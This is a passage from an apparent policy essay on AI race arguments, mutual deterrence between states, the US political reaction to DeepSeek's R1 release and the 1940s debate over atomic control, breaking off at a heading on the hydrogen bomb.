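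The third example is a strike on another country's data centres. If one country seems close to a transformative AI system, another might attack to prevent it from gaining an insurmountable lead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat this as the extreme case of national securitization working against global security. But Yudkowsky has also called for governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a worldwide moratorium. The attack would be the same in both cases, except that under a moratorium the attacking country would have stopped its own project.

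### Leading in order to make AI safe

Aschenbrenner combines the framings by treating an American lead as a way to gain time for alignment. Rendall and colleagues explain that he also wants Washington to use its position of strength to oversee an international safety regime. The argument has at least five premises:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
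2. The United States can gain a substantial lead and keep it.
3. China will not steal the technology, or attack before it is finished.
4. The American government will spend its lead on safety when the time comes.
5. China will then accept the American safety regime, or the United States can impose it at a tolerable cost.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the first premise of this reasoning, and also that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

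They consider three ways the United States might avoid the kind of Chinese attack that Futerman warned about in his critique of Aschenbrenner. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the construction and energy use would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. The last possibility weakens Aschenbrenner's argument most, because a lead long enough to allow caution is also long enough to tempt a rival to attack.

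The first premise also makes losing control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Researchers would then have very little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Even if they did, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier, so the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

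Supporters of racing have some good replies. Chinese leaders may be indifferent to superintelligence today and alarmed in two years, so the United States could have a reason to build a lead before they notice. An attack is also far from certain. Even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. As for democracy, Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States kept its present character, so the dispute is about whether it could do so during a race.

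A supporter could also weaken the first premise and claim only that AI will bring a large military advantage. This weaker claim avoids the internal critique but justifies much less. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

### Three risks that remain

Rendall and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that a country in an AI race risks being overtaken, provoking a war, or losing control of its systems. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. The argument does not depend on the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, so weakening that premise does not answer it.

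War could start without a deliberate attack on data centres. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two sides might each overestimate their strength and go to war expecting to win. A race would also encourage armed forces to automate decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Taiwan is a particular danger because China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

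A race makes losing control of AI more likely because safety research takes time and computing power that developers could otherwise use to get ahead. Secrecy would limit public debate, and Chinese and American researchers would find it harder to work together on safety.

Rendall and colleagues also observe that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them less likely to attack a rival's project, but also less likely to guard against their own systems. Persuading a government that superintelligence is a real possibility may therefore make that government more careful with its own systems but also more likely to attack a rival's project.

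### Would either country hold back?

Many supporters of racing doubt that China would stop if the United States did. They may be thinking of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. The table shows Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs for one country.

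| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone, but their text supports the order used here.)

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could make an agreement possible.

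The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A president who trusts American engineers to control a superintelligence might put that payoff at 9, and would then hold back only if the rival seemed more likely than not to do the same. At 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the president would race even if certain that the rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low number, but leaders would act on their own estimates.

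Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspecting superintelligence projects, which would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. But companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, and an inspector may struggle to tell which training runs are aimed at superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

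### Uncontrolled AI as a threat to every nation

Racing alone is less attractive to a leader if an uncontrolled AI would threaten the country that built it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this case in terms of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt chaired the commission that warned Congress about China. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplied data to AI developers.

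"Superintelligence Strategy" names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control. It argues that the risk of losing control is greatest when AI takes over AI research. Its example is a system that does research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a government that let this process run at full speed would probably lose control, and that one such failure would endanger every country.

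They also expect rivalry to make officials accept a risk of more than 10 per cent. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would not accept more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

The argument doesn't require anyone to put humanity before the nation, which makes it easier to put to a defence ministry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But if uncontrolled AI endangers every country, a government has a reason to stop its rivals' projects as well as its own. Officials usually trust their own engineers more than foreign ones, so they may agree that AI is dangerous but conclude that only the other country should slow down.

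Sharing safety research avoids some of this difficulty, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing requires little trust, but a government in a hurry may still ignore the research.

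### Deterring each other

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect governments to stop voluntarily. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause. They also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily observe it and China would not passively accept it. They propose that each power threaten sabotage to deter the others from seeking superintelligence, and call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

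A government would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data, openly attack the cooling system or power supply with cyberweapons, and bomb the data centre only as a late resort.

The first premise combines both framings. If a rival loses control of its superintelligence, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, other countries are defenseless against the rival. Officials therefore have a reason to stop the project without deciding whether to fear the AI or the rival.

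Governments must also be able to attack a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues say data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and another government could sabotage it before it was finished.

Governments must also be able to recognize a bid for superintelligence and expect their rivals to act against one. This is the weakest part of the argument. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but a rival might attack an ordinary commercial project or notice a dangerous one too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and an agreed ladder of escalation to reduce such mistakes. They also claim that mutual deterrence already exists by default, yet they say several companies are already trying to build superintelligence. Either governments do not yet consider these projects threatening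 or the threat of sabotage is not deterring the companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who helped write the triple-risk paper, had already examined the proposal in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They do not count it as racing, because both sides slow down. But if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. Protecting model weights from theft could therefore make deterrence harder if the same precautions kept saboteurs out. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the most capable governments.

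Their strategy also includes building more chips at home and adopting AI in the armed forces. They present the standoff as temporary. Even if it worked, it would postpone superintelligence while most other AI development continued, some of it faster than before.

### Whose developers have to slow down?

A mixed claim tends to restrain development when the speaker asks a government to limit its own developers immediately. Safeguards against biological misuse restrain it modestly, and an inspected agreement on superintelligence would restrain it much more. A mixed claim tends to speed up development when the speaker argues that safety depends on being ahead. Aschenbrenner's argument is an example, because it puts the spending first and any slowdown later.

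Deterrence could restrain both countries or push them to act sooner. It restrains them while each expects the other to detect and stop a project. But if one believes its data centres will soon be safe from sabotage, the other has a reason to attack first or speed up its own work.

Congress could try to secure both aims by funding a project on condition that training stop whenever independent testers find that they cannot control the system. The condition would barely affect the project while the danger was distant. If the testers did make that finding, the president might ask Congress to waive the condition, arguing that China was only months behind.

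## Did DeepSeek's release in January 2025 make Chinese AI a security emergency?

The president in that example would need evidence that China was only months behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied some on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best American models of the time. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own computers.

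### The first eighteen days

Washington reacted about a week after DeepSeek released R1. On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of President Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post reproduced by Fortune (2025). That night DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to top Apple's app store. Nusca (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday, erasing roughly $600 billion of its market value. Investors had expected better AI to need ever more of Nvidia's chips, and R1 gave them reason to doubt that.

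Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer mentioned the Sputnik comparison on the Senate floor that day. On Tuesday he went further, in a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," he said. He thought it would be far worse if China reached AGI first, and he asked for legislation and investment. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, accused China of stealing intellectual property and trying to get ahead in AI, and called this a serious threat to the economy and security.

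Trump was less alarmed. He told House Republicans in Florida on Monday that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries", but he also called cheaper AI "a positive" several times, according to the official text on GovInfo. In the same speech he described sending troops to the border to deal with migration, so his listeners could compare his reaction to DeepSeek with his response to something he considered an emergency.

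Other officials treated DeepSeek as a possible security problem. On Tuesday the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters that the National Security Council was looking into it (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). The US Navy warned its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" (TechNode, 2025). On Wednesday John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent the national security adviser a list of restrictions to consider (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

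On 7 February, a reporter asked Trump whether he believed DeepSeek was a national security threat. "No," he replied, and said the United States would benefit if AI became less expensive (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*, 2025). By then, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had moved to restrict DeepSeek on government devices. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, was surprised that the United States had not done so first, and KrASIA's *Is DeepSeek next in line for a TikTok-like US ban?* suggested that Trump's attitude was the reason.

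### What the Sputnik comparison does

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Americans usually remember what followed as a shock, then a race, then an American on the moon. Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" can therefore convey most of the grammar of security. China replaces the Soviet Union as the rival, although DeepSeek is a private company. The race creates a deadline because it has a finish line, which Schumer placed at AGI. The way out is a government response like the one after 1957, and Schumer opened Tuesday's speech by reminding senators that America had won that earlier race.

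Andreessen's post was hardly a securitizing move by itself, since he asked for nothing and may just have been impressed by the engineering. Schumer turned it into something close to one by warning of decline in every field, including the military, but he asked for the kind of bills and spending that Congress deals with every year.

The Sputnik comparison also presents the rival as the problem rather than the technology. Somebody who feared AI itself could have concluded from R1 that a capable model had become cheap and that nobody could recall it once people had copies. That concern is hard to express by comparing R1 to Sputnik, because nobody in 1957 worried that the satellite would escape human control. Neither Schumer in his speeches nor Trump in his remarks raised that concern.

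People who compared DeepSeek's release to Sputnik disagreed on the remedy. In 1958 the United States created NASA and the research agency now called DARPA, and NASA's budget later rose to nearly 5 per cent of federal spending. Schumer wanted a similar effort. Moolenaar wanted tighter export controls, and Trump promised to "unleash our tech companies". *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, contrasts the spending after 1957 with Trump's later proposals to cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 per cent and that of the National Science Foundation by 56 per cent. These agencies fund much more than AI research, but a government that believed it was facing another Sputnik would probably not have proposed these cuts.

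### Was the comparison misleading?

In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts found few meaningful parallels between DeepSeek's release and the launch of Sputnik. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips obtained before the United States restricted them in October 2023, so R1 was poor evidence that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that access to chips was the company's biggest difficulty.

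American companies had also experimented with many of the same techniques. Because DeepSeek published its models, these companies could adopt its improvements and apply them with more computing power. The United States had no similar way to catch up with the Soviet space programme after Sputnik.

DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1, compared with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Roberts points out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out hardware, staff and experiments, so the real cost was much higher. DeepSeek had published the figure in December, a month before the markets fell. When the alarm began in late January, the new development was that ordinary Americans were installing the app.

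Congress reacted to DeepSeek with skepticism as well as urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as the company claimed. Republican Senator John Cornyn repeated a suggestion that China might be lying, but he also thought that an open model would be good news for American companies if it worked.

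The journalist Fareed Zakaria took the opposite view in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, arguing that the episode was in some ways a bigger deal than the satellite. Few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy was generally more advanced than the American one, whereas DeepSeek was a private company competing in a field that Americans believed they dominated. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but much of the fear in 1957 was military. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, and R1 demonstrated nothing comparable.

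These objections show that the comparison was unfair, but it could still have persuaded people. Sputnik itself encouraged Americans to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. As with Iraq's supposed weapons, an audience can accept a false claim and act on it. The government's actions are therefore better evidence than the comparison's accuracy of whether Chinese AI became a security emergency.

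### What became of each proposal

| Measure sought | Outcome by November 2026 | Ordinary or extraordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove DeepSeek from government systems | Adopted in stages between January 2025 and July 2026 | Ordinary |
| Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Adopted in April 2025, relaxed from July 2025 | An extension of existing controls |
| Keep Chinese AI out of critical infrastructure | Still only a recommendation | Extraordinary if done under emergency powers |
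| Cut off trade, joint research and investment in AI with China | Not in force | Extraordinary |

The device bans went furthest. Fortune (2025) reported that some parts of the government, including the Pentagon's information systems agency, acted within days, and that Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek from government devices. On 6 February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed a federal ban modelled on an existing one for TikTok. Gottheimer spoke of "a five-alarm national security fire". Sixteen months later, their bill was still in the committee that had received it the day after its introduction, according to a copy of its record on wtfvote.us, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025).

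Congress did pass similar rules, but as part of the annual defence policy act of December 2025. One section bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring DeepSeek's systems, and another requires the intelligence agencies to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence secretary can waive the Pentagon's ban for research or counterterrorism, among other purposes. The law firm Freshfields describes these sections as continuing a decade of similar bans, such as the ban on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the defence act for 2019.

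The administration was weighing a broader ban in June 2025, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025), but the Department of Homeland Security did not order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products until 26 July 2026, eighteen months after R1 came out. It did not publish a notice of the order until October. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*. The department argued that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to data on DeepSeek's servers, and that the models might contain malware.

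These concerns are reasonable, but they are about leaks and faulty software. The order also covers American products built on DeepSeek's models. Such products can run entirely on American servers, which would remove the worry about Chinese servers, though malware might still be a concern. By Floyd's standard, all these bans were ordinary. A government may decide which software its employees use, and many companies made the same decision about DeepSeek.

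Two other proposals would have gone well beyond the government's own computers. One was a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, to prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, restrict research with Chinese organizations and ban some investments. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, criticized the bill as a threat to the open-source software on which many AI systems depend. Such a law would have interfered with the normal freedom of companies and scientists, and its supporters could have justified it only by citing the threat. No such ban was in force in 2026, when Airbnb was using a Chinese company's models in its customer support and Anysphere had built a coding model on one from Moonshot.

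In the other far-reaching request of their January letter, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi suggested using Executive Order 13873 to keep Chinese AI out of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Trump issued that order in 2019 to declare a national emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks. Extending that emergency to AI models would have been extraordinary by Floyd's standard. But in November 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, were still urging the government to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

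### The House committee's report

The most forceful securitizing move came after the first alarm had passed. On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar's committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". An accompanying statement called the app "a weapon". The committee's main accusations were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through a company with military links, altered answers to suit Chinese propaganda, had very probably copied capabilities from American models, and appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips.

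The committee's remedies were milder than its language. It wanted to expand export controls, enforce them better and prepare for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI. ML Strategies (2025), a Washington consultancy, lists details such as incentives for people in the industry to report violations and closer Commerce Department monitoring of Chinese progress. Most of this is routine administration, and the committee asked for nothing on the scale that a threat to the country's survival would call for.

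The accusation about chips was also less damaging than it sounds, because it does not show that DeepSeek broke the export controls. The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted", but a company can legally own such chips if it bought them before the restriction. In its January letter, the committee had noted that Nvidia designed the H800 to fall outside the controls and that the H20 was still outside them. This supports the committee's argument that the rules had been updated too slowly.

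### Chip controls before and after DeepSeek

The United States had already expanded its 2022 chip controls in 2023 and 2024. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump signed a trade memorandum that included a review of export controls. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked for a restriction on the H20 as part of that review.

In April 2025, the administration began to require a licence for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. DeepSeek's release may have contributed to this decision, but the timing is only weak evidence. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern officials already had before DeepSeek released R1. A historian would need records of the discussions between January and April to show that the release tipped the decision.

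The administration's later decisions mostly favoured looser controls on chip exports. In May 2025 it dropped a Biden rule, issued a week before R1, that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. In July it said it would let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and in December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Schumer accused him of "selling out America" in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*. The following month, The Tribune's *US lawmaker flags Nvidia tech use by China's PLA* reports, Moolenaar again asked for tighter controls in a letter to the commerce secretary, alleging that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's technology and that the Chinese military had later acquired it.

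DeepSeek could not settle the argument over controls because both sides could cite it as evidence. Supporters said the controls must be working because DeepSeek's founder had complained about them. Opponents said the controls had led Chinese engineers to learn to do more with less. Trump's decisions were closer to the opponents' view, although the money may also have mattered to him.

### An argument for fewer rules

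Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, before anyone in Washington was discussing R1. Three days later he signed another order making American dominance in AI official policy and calling for an action plan within six months. DeepSeek therefore cannot have caused the turn towards deregulation, though it gave the administration a new way to defend that turn.

In his Florida speech, Trump praised his repeal of Biden's "destructive" AI rules just before he brought up DeepSeek. Leavitt claimed the next day that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed DeepSeek, whereas Trump had loosened regulation. Axios countered that Biden had restricted China's access to chips to preserve the American lead. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also blamed Biden's AI policies for DeepSeek's progress.

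DeepSeek's release could also have been used to argue for more AI regulation. The law firm Mintz wrote in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* (2025) that the shock might push the administration away from its hands-off approach, since export controls are also a form of regulation. Some members of Congress wanted clearer federal standards. But the administration stayed with deregulation in both Vance's Paris speech in February and the July action plan. In its March submission for the plan, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrowing and asked for relief from state AI laws.

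DeepSeek is weak evidence against regulation. Biden's order had mainly required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and it is hard to see how these reports could have let a Chinese competitor catch up. DeepSeek itself had to follow Chinese rules on registration and political content that were stricter than any in force in the United States.

By the end of 2025, the argument for fewer rules on American AI developers no longer depended on DeepSeek. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order cited a race with adversaries but did not name DeepSeek. Moolenaar continued to cite the company in 2026, but he wanted restrictions on chips and Chinese models rather than fewer rules for American developers.

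### Did the securitization succeed?

There is a respectable case that DeepSeek's release made Chinese AI a security emergency. Members of both parties accepted that DeepSeek was a security matter, Congress named the company in a statute, and by July 2026 every part of the federal government was either removing its products or under orders to do so. That is enough to meet Floyd's definition of success. In a November 2026 report, Moolenaar and Garbarino proposed extending the bans from DeepSeek to all Chinese models, after a seven-month investigation found the models widespread in the American economy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment had already told GZERO Media in January 2025 that the real question was what would happen if China led in freely downloadable models.

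The three-step test makes the case for a security emergency look weaker. There were several securitizing moves, but most speakers warned of lost leadership or stolen data rather than national destruction. Congress formally supported bans on government use, but those bans were routine. The president was the audience that mattered most for export controls and emergency powers, and he publicly denied that there was a threat. Hawley's bill and the use of emergency powers over infrastructure would have been extraordinary measures, but nobody adopted either.

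The case that securitization did not succeed is stronger. The government came to treat DeepSeek as an official security risk, much as it had Huawei, but it did not treat Chinese AI as a national emergency. An emergency would also have been hard to reconcile with the government's priorities. Trump agreed to sell Chinese companies chips for building better chatbots in the same month that Congress barred the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's.

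## Why did fear of the Soviet Union prevail over fear of the bomb?

In January 2025 hardly anyone in Washington argued that DeepSeek's model was dangerous in itself. After Hiroshima, by contrast, Americans argued about the dangers of both the bomb and the Soviet Union, and for some months those who feared the bomb seemed to be winning. But in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, potentially hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, because he thought the Soviet Union could build one too.

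### The bomb as the threat

Some physicists worried about the bomb before it was built. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating controls. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

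In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made a similar case in a secret report to the War Department. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. Without an international agreement, they predicted, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the world learned of the weapon. The Franck Report also appealed to American self-interest by arguing that the United States, with its people and factories crowded into a few large cities, had more to lose from such a race than a country whose population was more spread out.

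After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby politicians. In March 1946 their new federation published "One World or None", a short book with chapters by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had inspected Hiroshima, described what a similar bomb would do to New York. The book sold more than 100,000 copies. Its title combines a threat with a way out, though readers could disagree about how much independence their own country would have to give up for "one world".

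The danger from the bomb was still mostly in the future. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, writes that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct, but the United States had only about seven atomic bombs at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union had none. Like people who warn about superintelligence today, the scientists were asking governments to act on a danger that did not yet fully exist.

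The government took up their main proposal, international control, surprisingly quickly. Truman endorsed it in November 1945, partly because of public pressure. His secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped the bomb would give him an advantage over Soviet negotiators, and he became more interested in international control once he found that it didn't. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, led the committee's consultants and drafted most of their report.

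The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the committee finished in March 1946, assumed that inspectors could not stop countries from cheating. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run their own power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless in a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out that denaturing does not work reliably.

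Governments had not seriously considered a plan like this for any other weapon in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe think they considered this one because the bomb was spectacular, the scientists had prestige, and a terrible war had just persuaded many people that ordinary diplomacy had failed.

But officials supported international control for various reasons. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy in his own department and away from Congress. Others thought that negotiating would be popular and that they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in January 1946 that the choice was between an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and supremacy, for which the United States would need "the best, the biggest and the most". Someone who agreed with Groves could give up on the agreement and start asking for more bombs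 without becoming any less afraid of them.

### The Soviet Union as the threat

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents about a spy ring that was looking for atomic information. The public learned of it only in February 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe link the news to a major drop in support for international control among both the public and officials. They suggest Groves may have leaked the story, though other historians suspect the FBI.

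The spy case was especially alarming because most people believed there was a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who stole it build a bomb. Scientists replied that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was the engineering, but they convinced few people. The case also made the scientists look unreliable. Rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate scientists at the Oak Ridge plant, and some became less willing to argue for international control.

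On 22 February 1946, a week after Canada confirmed the spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent the State Department his "Long Telegram" from Moscow. He argued that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist and that Soviet leaders had a neurotic view of the world, so concessions would not win their trust. His readers were a small group of officials, many of whom were already looking for an explanation of Soviet behaviour. In early March, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. All this happened before Acheson and Lilienthal's committee finished its report.

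In March 1947 Truman took the case against the Soviet Union to Congress, asking for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communist pressure. He described the world as choosing between two ways of life, and the policy became known as the Truman Doctrine. The Senate approved the aid by 67 votes to 23 and the House by 287 to 107. The Senate never voted on a proposal for international control of the bomb, because diplomats had failed to agree on a treaty.

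### What the public wanted

The polls that Zaidi and Dafoe collect from histories of the period suggest that many Americans feared the bomb but also wanted to keep it.

| Date | Finding |
|---|---|
| September 1945 | About 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries |
| September 1945 | 90% thought the United States could not keep the secret for long |
| October 1945 | 67% wanted the main powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war |
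| October 1945 | 17% supported control through the UN Security Council |
| 1947 | A majority thought atomic bombs made war less likely, and a majority would have been willing to start an atomic war |
| October 1947 | About 60% thought the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs "in quantity" |

The two October 1945 results conflict less than they seem to. A promise never to use the bomb would have let the United States keep both its bombs and its secret, whereas control through the Security Council might have required giving up both. The wording of the questions could also explain the difference. Either way, the 67 per cent is better evidence that the public morally supported restraint than that it would accept the measures the scientists wanted.

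The 1945 polls also show that most people were already reluctant to share, five months before they heard of Gouzenko, so he did not create that reluctance.

The public was wrong to think in October 1947 that the Soviet Union already had bombs, since its first test was still almost two years away. Groves made the opposite mistake, usually saying from late 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years. Both mistakes made international control less attractive. People who thought the enemy already had bombs wanted more of their own, and those who expected a twenty-year monopoly saw no need to bargain it away soon.

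Groves was hard to contradict because he controlled the information. Several scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner than he did could not argue their case properly, because secrecy rules stopped them from comparing what they knew. Even military planners had to guess how many bombs the United States had. In January 1946 they drew up a plan that required 196, when it had fewer than ten.

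Some military leaders thought too much fear of the bomb could be dangerous. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in one report that it might harm national security to impress "the horrors of future wars of mass destruction" on democratic peoples while populations in police states knew nothing about them.

### Negotiations at the United Nations

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and rewrote important parts of it. Five days after he presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a Soviet plan.

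| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs mines and dangerous plants? | An international authority | The authority runs dangerous plants, but private companies can mine and refine | National governments |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In stages, once the authority exists | In stages, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
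| What happens to cheats? | The plan sets no penalties, but seizing a plant would alert everyone | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto remains |

Baruch opened by telling the commission that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones). The American government was officially using the language of humanity securitization. But the plan also protected American interests, because the United States could learn where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and how far its research had got, then withdraw before giving up anything important.

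Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

Gromyko's plan was at least as one-sided, since the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they could reliably check whether the Soviets were building some. Most of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much that he would have found it difficult to compromise.

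By the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had written most of the original proposal, asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks because he no longer thought the Soviet Union could be a partner.

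The extraordinary measure that did become law, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, was domestic. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. Few Americans would have accepted either provision for another industry in peacetime. Congress put the programme under a civilian commission, as most scientists wanted. But scientists had spent much of 1946 lobbying over the law, which left them less time to examine the plan for the United Nations.

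### The hydrogen bomb

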